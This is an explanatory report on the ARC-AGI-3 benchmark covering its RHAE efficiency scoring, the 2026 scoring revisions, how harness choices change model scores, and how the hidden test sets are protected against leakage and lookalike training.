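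For tests that require specialist knowledge, such as FrontierMath, models have to be compared with experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues put specialists at about 70% and leading models at 85–88%. ARC-AGI-3 has no obvious experts, since its environments are meant to be new to everyone.

To calculate the score, ARC Prize uses the upper-median number of actions among the testers who completed each level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

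## Scoring people and models on one scale

ARC-AGI-3 converts action counts into a percentage called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Every key press or click that affects the environment counts as an action, but a model's reasoning and its use of internal tools do not.

### From actions to a percentage

The calculation begins with a single level. ARC Prize ranks the testers who completed it by how many actions they took, and the middle tester's count becomes the human baseline, *h*. If the number of testers is even, the higher of the two middle counts is the baseline. With either four or five testers, this is the third-lowest count. If the model completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is

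min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A model that needs as many actions as the baseline scores 100%, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. A level the model does not complete scores zero.

ARC Prize limits the reward for beating the baseline with a cap of 1.15, but its documents are inconsistent about how the cap applies. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of up to 132% on a level, while the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%. The text is correct, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also limits the score for a level to 1.15. Two papers about agents that play the environments, *Workspace Optimization* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026), also give the official scorer's formula, which squares the ratio before applying the cap. A model therefore reaches the maximum score for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the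 baseline.

The environment score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. Real environments have at least six levels. In one with six, the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 4.8% of the score and the last for 28.6%.

A second cap limits the environment score to the weighted share of levels completed. A model that completes four levels out of five cannot score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it takes. *Witness* (2026), a paper about another puzzle benchmark that uses RHAE, explains that efficient play on one level can make up for inefficient play on another, but never for an unsolved level. The final RHAE is the plain average of all the environment scores.

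### One performance, several scores

Suppose a model plays a five-level environment and fails the last level.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Ratio | Squared | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

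The contributions add up to 5.5, which divided by 15 gives 36.7%. This is below the completion cap of 66.7%, so the cap has no effect. Other reasonable rules score the same performance anywhere from 0% to 80%.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of environments completed | 0% |
| RHAE | 36.7% |
| RHAE without squaring | 46.7% |
| RHAE with equal weights for all levels | 50% |
| Weighted share of levels completed | 66.7% |
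| Plain share of levels completed | 80% |

The rule can also change which of two models comes first. A second model that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each has an RHAE of 25% and loses to the first. Without squaring, it would score 50% and win narrowly. Scored only on completion, it would get 100% and win easily.

A similar spread appeared on launch day. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in the company's own software on the public environments. The system's RHAE was 36%, but it completed 62% of the levels (113 of 182) and 28% of the environments (7 of 25).

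### Why ARC Prize chose these rules

ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole environment, five wasted actions on the sixth level would matter as much as doubling the length of the first. Separate scores also show where a model struggles and remove any incentive to waste actions on one level after saving some on another.

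Squaring is meant to separate near-human play from much less efficient play. Without it, a model that took twice as many actions as the human baseline would receive half the credit, which ARC Prize considered too generous. Squaring also leaves very little credit for brute force, since a system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1% on the level instead of 10%.

In its official tests, ARC Prize stops a model on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. It sets this limit because testing a leading model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible because a level that took more actions would earn almost nothing anyway.

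This is true of the level itself, but players have to complete the levels in order, so a model that runs out of actions on one level never reaches the rest. Suppose a model would need 60 actions to complete a first level with a baseline of 10, and would then match the baseline on the other four levels. It would score 93.5% without the limit and zero with it. This is quite possible, since leading models tend to play efficiently once they understand an environment. The risk is greatest on short opening levels. If the baseline is five actions, the model has only 25 to discover what the controls do.

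### The dispute at the launch

The scoring was stricter when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The baseline for a level was the second-lowest human action count, and the level score could not exceed 100%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize excluded the best player so that an exceptional performance would not set the standard. Critics objected that the second-best of about ten people is not typical either. If the second-best tester took 10 actions and a typical tester took 15, the typical tester would score only 44%.

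They also objected to the squaring and to the lack of a plain completion rate. Models that perform very differently can get similarly low RHAE scores. A model that finished every level but took five times as many actions as people would score 4%. A model that matched people on the first level of every six-level environment, which is a tutorial, and finished no others would score 4.8%.

Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that the formula was meant to discount brute force and to reward success on the harder levels more than on the tutorials. He called the second-best human action count very achievable because it was well above the fewest actions a first-time player could need. He also defended the formula as fairly standard because it was inspired by Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), a measure from robot navigation that gives a robot more credit for reaching its goal by a shorter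 route. SPL is a good precedent for combining success and efficiency in one number, but not for squaring, because it uses the plain ratio of the shortest route to the route taken.

Squaring cannot account for most of the gap between models and people, although the critics were right that RHAE alone is hard to interpret. Because of the action limit, every completed level scores at least 4%, so the weighted share of levels completed can be at most 25 times the RHAE. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the revised launch table, 0.50%, so it completed at most 12.5% of the levels by weight and would have scored at most 2.5% without squaring. Its share could be higher in a plain count of levels, since early levels carry little weight. Even so, the model was far from completing the benchmark under the official conditions.

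ARC Prize's published code changelog shows that the foundation added squaring and level weights to its official scoring on 9 March, about two weeks before the launch. These rules attracted the most criticism, and their timing gave critics another reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the foundation chose them to lower the models' scores.

### The April 2026 revision

On 14 April ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the upper median and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. It changed the baseline because it had found that an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution to a level. It raised the cap because it had seen players beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%.

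For example, suppose a player takes at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline on each of the first four levels of a five-level environment, then 10% more on the last. Under the old cap, the environment score is 94.2%. Under the new one, the four bonuses raise the average to 104.2%, which the completion cap reduces to 100%.

The new baseline is more lenient only on levels that four or more people finished. With two or three successful testers, the upper median and the second-best player are the same person. In five of the 25 public environments, only two or three people completed the last level, which has the greatest weight, so the new rule doesn't change the baseline for that level. If all ten testers finish a level, as they did throughout r11l, the baseline moves from the second-best player to the sixth-best.

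ARC Prize put the overall effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is small for a person who scores 50%, but it is twice the score of a model at 0.25%. The revision is partly why the launch results appear in two versions.

| Model | Reported at launch | Revised table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
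| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

A more lenient baseline could have doubled Opus 4.6's score. Because of the squaring, the score doubles if the baseline rises by 41% on the levels the model completed. But GPT-5.4's score fell, and a more lenient baseline cannot lower the score for the same actions on the same levels. Something else must also have changed, such as the runs or the environments.

ARC Prize released new versions of 15 public environments on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Workspace Optimization* reports that their combined baseline rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, although the baseline fell in two of them. One environment, cn04, also gained a level. A difference between public-set scores from before and after that date may therefore reflect the model, the rules or the environments. The paper's remedy is to record the exact version of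 every environment tested.

The revision kept the squaring, which people still complain about. In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous critic momom2 argues that the score is informative mainly when a model is already close to human performance. The formula supports this, because a model that completes a level in twice the human number of actions scores 25%, which leaves three quarters of the range from 0% to 100% between that and matching the human number. momom2 also considers the baselines noisy, and squaring amplifies the noise. If chance raises a baseline by 10%, the score for the same play rises by 21%, unless it reaches the cap.

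### What a score of 100% means

OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Its post about GPT-5.6 Sol says the estimate comes from the official gameplay logs but doesn't explain the calculation. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human figure because it makes its models look better by comparison. momom2 had independently estimated roughly 40–80% by reading values off ARC Prize's graphs with a language model's help.

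The published human results make an average of around 48% plausible for the whole public set. For the five public environments with exactly ten plays each, ARC Prize lists how many levels every tester completed. The weighted share of levels completed, which is the most the testers could have scored, averages 100% in r11l, 74% in ar25, 71% in vc33, 46% in ft09 and 44% in ka59. The mean of the five is 67%, but testers who used more actions than the baseline would have scored less than this maximum.

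This changes how far a model seems to be from human performance. In the same post, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public set with the company's preferred settings. That is about 62 points below a perfect score but 10 below the estimated human average. The comparison does not apply directly to the official leaderboard, which uses hidden environments.

A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical tester achieved. ARC Prize describes it as completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, but its formula is slightly looser. A player who earns full bonuses on the first four levels of a five-level environment can take 19% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%. If the cap worked as the equation in *ARC-AGI-3* implies, the player could take 67% more.

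The human baseline is also a composite, because ARC Prize finds the middle player separately for each level. No tester had to match it throughout a whole environment, let alone all 135.

Because RHAE caps its scores, it stops distinguishing between models at the top of the scale. In the test setup where it did best, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize reports its score as 98.6%, but a model that matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100%. To address this, *Witness* also reports scores without the caps, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system that plays the environments from images, reports total actions alongside RHAE.

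### What counting actions leaves out

ARC Prize chose the number of actions to represent several resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, including data, time, computing power and risk. This works reasonably well for data and risk, because each action gives the player new information and, in many environments, can also lead to a loss. A completion rate would show that Astra had solved an environment, but not how much experience it needed.

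The number of actions is a poor measure of time and computing power, because a model can reason for any length of time before each action, whereas human testers had a time limit. OpenAI's preferred settings cut the number of output tokens, the pieces of text a model generates, to about a sixth, but this would not have changed the model's RHAE if it had made exactly the same moves.

Neither people nor models were told that fewer actions would earn a higher score, and the bonus for people depended only on completion. Some testers still restarted a level after solving it to solve it more efficiently. The score therefore depends partly on how quickly a player learns and partly on whether the player tries to save actions without being asked.

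RHAE also leaves out cost, although ARC Prize's leaderboard shows the cost of each run beside the score. Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private environments at a cost of $18,817, or about $342 per environment. ARC Prize calculates that a human attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. It notes that most of this pays for the person's time, and that the energy the brain uses in an attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The fairer comparison is between $342 and $12.78, because Astra's price also covers much more than electricity.

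## Choosing the software around the model

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so it can use information from its earlier moves in an environment only if it is in the text the model receives before its next move. The harness is the software that prepares this text and carries out the model's choices.

After each action, the harness converts the new frame into something the model can read, usually a grid of characters. It adds the instructions, the available actions and a record of play so far, and sends all of this to the model. It then finds the chosen action in the reply and passes it to the environment. The harness also determines whether the record includes the whole reply or only the action, and the model's reasoning or only its conclusions. When the record gets too long, the harness has to delete or shorten part of it. Some harnesses also let the model run code,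 or add a supervisor that steps in when the model stops making progress.

All of this can change the score without changing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol has scored from 13% to 95% on the public environments with different harnesses.

### Why ARC Prize started with a minimal setup

At the launch, ARC Prize decided not to use harnesses designed for the benchmark for its official leaderboard. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. The only memory aid was a line in the prompt: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model could use this to leave notes for its next turn, but the prompt did not suggest doing so. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, it reworded the prompt to invite such notes, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The official scores therefore don't all come from exactly the same setup.

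*ARC-AGI-3* explains the decision by saying that the leaderboard should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for it. In the extreme case, a harness can contain the answers. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying recorded human games. A harness can also help less directly, for example if its developer knows what ARC-AGI-3 environments are like and writes suitable strategies into the instructions.

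The foundation also had some experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build general harnesses with three public environments in mind (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the environment tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

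ARC Prize concluded that the model had no trouble reading the frames or using the interface, which seems right, since it could nearly master an environment with the right strategy. ARC Prize also concluded that gains from custom harnesses do not carry over to unseen environments, but these two results are weak evidence for that. ARC Prize itself says tr87 was not among the three environments the researchers had targeted, so the 97.1% looks like a success on an unseen environment. bp35 was one of the hardest public environments for people too.

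### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had recently won a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that came out after the model's training data ended. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and traced much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text that a model generates before its visible reply. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the environment again each time.

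The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the conversation holds at most 42 frames. The human baselines for the public environments average about 410 actions per environment, and some actions produce several frames. Even a model that played as efficiently as people would therefore have lost most of its history by the end.

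OpenAI built its own version of the harness on its current API, the interface through which other software uses its models. It turned on one setting that retains private reasoning between actions and another, called compaction, that summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to restart its reasoning. OpenAI does not report separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear which mattered more.

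OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but it did not invent these settings for the benchmark. It uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if they are available to everyone who uses the API. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

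The result does not show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was only time to test Opus 5 at "high" reasoning effort, at least one step below the maximum. In the official harness, Sol scored much higher on the public set than on the semi-private set. If the new settings had raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would have scored only about 22% on the semi-private set.

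The official comparison between 30.2% and 7.8% may not have been fair either. According to The Decoder, critics asked whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

### Which errors came from the model

Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had attributed similar failures mainly to the models. It covered 160 replays by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. The ARC Prize team wrote a correct strategy for each public environment, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the team ran it again in a mode that asked for more explicit explanations. It may have behaved differently in that mode than in the scored runs.

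The most common error was to identify what an action did without working out how to use it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never inferred that it had to turn the container the right way and dip it to reproduce the picture in the corner.

As in ARC Prize's early tests, the models mistook environments for familiar games. GPT-5.5 identified ls20 as possibly Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

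In other cases a model won a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Some of these failures look like consequences of the harness. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified that the environment involved mirror images, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A model that has to interpret the screen afresh at every turn could easily waver like this. In the same environment, Opus 4.7 found at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then invented rules about punching holes. Lost reasoning and a shortened history could both have contributed.

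Other failures are harder to blame on forgetting. A model can mistake ls20 for Breakout at first sight, before there is anything to forget. Opus 4.7 made its two observations in cd82 only a couple of steps apart. In ka59 it remembered its theory, but the theory was wrong. The harness might still have made that last failure worse, because a short note can record a conclusion and leave out the doubts that came with it.

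Replays from a single harness cannot separate these causes. Changing only the harness or only the model is more informative. OpenAI changed only the harness, and Sol's score on the public set rose 25 points, so at least that much of its shortfall there came from the harness. But Sol still fell well short of 100%, and later models did far better without the two settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's minimal setup, eight times Sol's score.

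The better models seem to have reasoned in ways that also produce better notes. ARC Prize observed that Astra expressed the mechanics of an environment as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had already turned some environments into algebra and written equations for reflections. A compact set of rules is much easier to carry from one turn to the next than a long description of the screen.

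### The two official harnesses

With Astra's release in September 2026, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal setup that is the same for every provider, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features to preserve reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says the two "answer different evaluation questions".

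| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | See below |

ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2 but does not name the harness. The score is presumably from a Provider Adapter, since it is far above 81.2%. If so, the choice of harness changes which model comes first, because Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2 points with the adapters. The adapters also bring all four models' scores so close to 100% that the differences mean little.

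The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. At "high" effort, it scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The adapter therefore added about 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort.

Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less than its best run in the Standard harness ($18,817 compared with $26,098). More reasoning reduced the cost too, because the model finished in fewer actions and so needed fewer requests. In the Standard harness, the run at "medium" effort cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%.

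Part of the saving came from avoiding repeated work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports results for the 167 combinations of environment and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The adapter's higher success rate cannot explain the difference, because both harnesses solved every combination compared.

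The most surprising result is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If the setting really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so most of its benefit must have come from something else, most likely better access to the history. The model may also have done some reasoning in its visible replies.

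All of these runs cost more than the $10,000 that the testing policy allows per run, so ARC Prize evidently made exceptions. Strictly enforcing the limit could have changed the results, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that if a model does not produce a full set of results, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. The limit would therefore have lowered Astra's score more in the Standard harness, where the model needed more requests.

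### How the scores spread

Headlines often omitted the harness used to produce a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with a score of 99.9% without naming the harness. Many reports then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

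The foundation's list of results has the same weakness. It covers the following scores from the second half of 2026, none with a harness named:

| Month | Listed scores on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 30.2%, GPT-5.6 7.8%, Grok 4.5 0.3% |
| August | Grok 4.6 2.1% |
| September | GPT-6 99.95%, GPT-6.1 Sol 96.4%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 72.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35.0%, Grok 4.7 10.1%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 3.3% |
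| October | Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 5.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 2.8%, Muse Spark Open 0.4%, Mercury 3 Preview 0.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, Inkling 2 Small 2.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% without it, so readers cannot tell from this list whether Sonnet 5.5, at 72.4%, was far behind GPT-6.2 Astra or slightly ahead of it. Likewise, the low scores of many smaller models may reflect weaker reasoning, the lack of an adapter, or both.

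### Custom harnesses on the public set

Other developers have done much more than retain reasoning and compress the history. They ran their systems themselves on the 25 public environments, so their results come from a different test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts such scores if the system is general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize does not normally verify them.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema. It has the model write the rules of an environment as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan the next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

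Schema reached 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any environment where Opus scored below 80%, and the researchers kept the higher result. The Sol version followed the same rule, but its second run used higher reasoning effort. In both versions, a second run could raise a score but never lower it. ARC Prize's official scores come from a single run.

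NVIDIA reports a score of 100% for its agent system AVO with Claude Opus 5. The system completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, about 35% fewer than the combined human baseline. NVIDIA originally developed AVO to speed up programs that run on its chips. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that suggests a new approach when the main agent gets stuck.

Opus 5 officially scored 30.2%, but NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The two tests used different reasoning settings and environments, and ARC Prize's replay harness shows that even a system with no intelligence can score 100% on the public set. Still, these results are hard to dismiss entirely, because Schema and AVO work in different ways and both got nearly perfect play from models with modest official scores.

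They also show that Chollet's distinction is hard to apply. Retained reasoning and compaction clearly pass, since OpenAI's customers already use them for other work. AVO's core comes from another field, but NVIDIA built a special interface for ARC-AGI-3 and based parts of it on *VISTA*, an earlier system for playing the environments. Schema's method of writing and testing a program could help in many fields, but its developers present it as a way to play these environments.

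### Which comparison is fair

The case for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same instructions and the same means of remembering, so a provider cannot gain an advantage by offering better software around a weaker model. It also leaves more for outsiders to inspect. The adapter preserves reasoning in a form that ARC Prize calls "opaque", which makes it harder to find out what a model carried from one action to the next.

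But a common setup does not affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it may lower their scores more than those of a model that relies on written notes. In the results above, the gap between the harnesses is 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and probably about 17 for Fable 5.2. The Standard harness partly tests how well a model takes notes. It is also not completely uniform, since ARC Prize acknowledges that a provider could be using tools behind its API without outsiders knowing.

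A stronger argument for the adapter is that ARC Prize's human testers could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, along with what they had tried since the first level. A model that has to rediscover a rule uses extra actions, so its action count is a poor measure of how quickly it first learned the rule.

At the launch, ARC Prize objected to help designed for a particular task, and general-purpose memory is not designed for one. One could still object that compaction is an extra piece of software, whereas a person's memory is part of the person. But ARC Prize expected the boundary between a model and the software around it to move. It pointed out that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, began as something outsiders added and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

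The Provider Adapter is therefore better for testing whether an AI system learns as efficiently as people do, while the Standard harness is more useful for finding which model copes best with the same limited support.

### What a score report has to state

A report of a score should state which harness and prompt version produced it, and what the harness kept between actions. It should also state which environments the system played, whether the system had tools, and how much reasoning effort it used. If there was more than one run, the report should explain how the final score was chosen, as Zeng and colleagues do for Schema. It should also list any limits on actions or spending, the actual cost, and who ran the test.

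ARC Prize already publishes most of this for its official tests, including the model's configuration, the code and replays of individual environments. But people who quote the scores rarely include these details. For Astra, they fit into two sentences: "In ARC Prize's test on the 55 semi-private environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, in one run that cost $26,098. With OpenAI's Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning and compresses the history, it scored 98.6% at the same effort for $17,332."

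## Keeping the test unseen and knowing when it is used up

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is evidence of fast learning only if the 55 semi-private environments were new to the model. A person tested at ARC Prize's centre has almost certainly never seen them, but a model's training data includes a large part of the internet, and its developer may have trained it on games much like those in the test.

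### How a hidden test leaks

In the simplest kind of leak, a test item ends up in a later model's training data because someone published it or because a provider stored a tester's requests containing it. Keeping the items and the answer key secret protects against this.

Keeping a test secret does not stop a developer from training a model on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this with the grid puzzles. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model. This can produce millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, many of the generated puzzles will resemble hidden puzzles that the developer has never seen. The same method could work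 for environments, because a program can detect a win.

By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles is less intelligent than one that gets the same score without practice, but the benchmark reports only the score.

Training on generated puzzles does not guarantee a high score. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, relied heavily on such training to win the 2025 competition, which allowed it, but the team's small model solved only 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

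### The colour codes in Gemini 3's reasoning

ARC Prize believes that training on ARC-AGI data has raised leading models' scores on the first two versions of the benchmark. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It sent the model puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses for 3 and 6.

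This is unlikely to be luck, because a model that knew the ten colours but not their numbers would match both correctly about once in 90 attempts. Gemini 3 had probably recognised the puzzles from their format.

It is less clear what the model had learned from its training data. The public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have been online since 2019, so a model could learn which colour each digit stands for without training on lookalike puzzles or seeing a hidden one. ARC Prize (2025) wrote in its analysis of the 2025 competition that it could not tell whether the training was deliberate, or exactly how much the training had helped. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols would be one way to estimate how much a model gains from recognising the format.

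### How ARC Prize protects ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize published only 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 environments. It uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for the competition, in which entrants' systems run without internet access. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, which gave entrants more to train on but also gave developers more examples to imitate.

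The foundation also designed the private environments to differ from the public ones. They have a wider range of mechanics with little overlap, so practicing on imitations of the public environments should help less. However, all the environments use the same grid, small set of actions and published design rules, so a developer could generate practice environments from the rules instead of the examples.

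Testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private environments to its provider's servers. For GPT-6 Astra alone, ARC Prize published results for six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses, a total of twelve runs on OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain this data, and it does not enable web search, which could leak the items. It also refuses to test models repeatedly to help providers improve them. It still expects that some data may leak over time, so it calls the set semi-private.

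If a provider targets the hidden sets, the foundation can remove its results and ban it from future tests, but only if the foundation finds out. The foundation also requires commercial providers to have revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies with many customers need models that are useful outside a benchmark. The revenue rule is a weak safeguard because a large company can build a generally useful model and still train it for a well-known test. By 2025, four leading developers were reporting ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation.

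### Reading the gap between public and semi-private scores

ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Anyone can train on the public items, so scores on them may be inflated from the start. If the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private items may have leaked too.

This check depends on whether the public or the semi-private set is harder, and ARC Prize's documents contradict each other. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated April 2026, describes the public environments as easier. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize calls them harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Neither document explains the change.

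Suppose the public set is easier, and a model with no prior exposure would score 60% on it and 50% on the semi-private set. A leak that raises the semi-private score to 58% would shrink the gap from 10 points to 2, and the smaller gap would reveal the leak. Now suppose the public set is harder, and the same model would score 50% on it and 60% on the semi-private set. A leak that raises the semi-private score to 68% would widen the gap from 10 points to 18, so anyone watching for a smaller gap would miss the leak.

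We can't tell from model scores alone which set is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. The public environments may have been easier, or Sol may have learned something about them in training, since they had been online for months.

The same problem affects older results. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that many models did much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, and names contamination as the likely cause. But ARC Prize says the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 are easier, so even a model that had never seen them should do somewhat worse on the semi-private ones.

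When the foundation verifies outside submissions, it allows the public and semi-private scores to differ by 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A system that scores 50% on the public ARC-AGI-3 set can score from 35% to 65% on the semi-private set and still pass, so a substantial leak could go undetected. The comparison also detects training on lookalikes poorly, because such training can raise both scores together, and it is uninformative once both scores are near 100%.

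ARC Prize has published human results only for the public set. Because the testers had not practised on either set, their average scores on both would show which is harder, without revealing any hidden environment.

### How long each version lasted

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which further trains a model on each new puzzle's examples. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 88% that December.

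Memorised answers probably don't explain most of this progress. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they did not reason at length before answering. Those models had presumably been trained on much the same web pages as the reasoning models, so training on pages about the puzzles was not enough to do well on them.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. By that December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the start-up Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's method has a model write a program for each puzzle, run it and correct the errors. A year later, the competition winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles.

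ARC-AGI-3 lasted only from 25 March 2026 to 3 September, when ARC Prize published Astra's near-perfect score with the Provider Adapter.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, 2025) | 91.25% (competition, December 2026) | About 20 months |
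| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Opus 4.6, at launch) | 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, 62.7% in the Standard harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | About 5 months |

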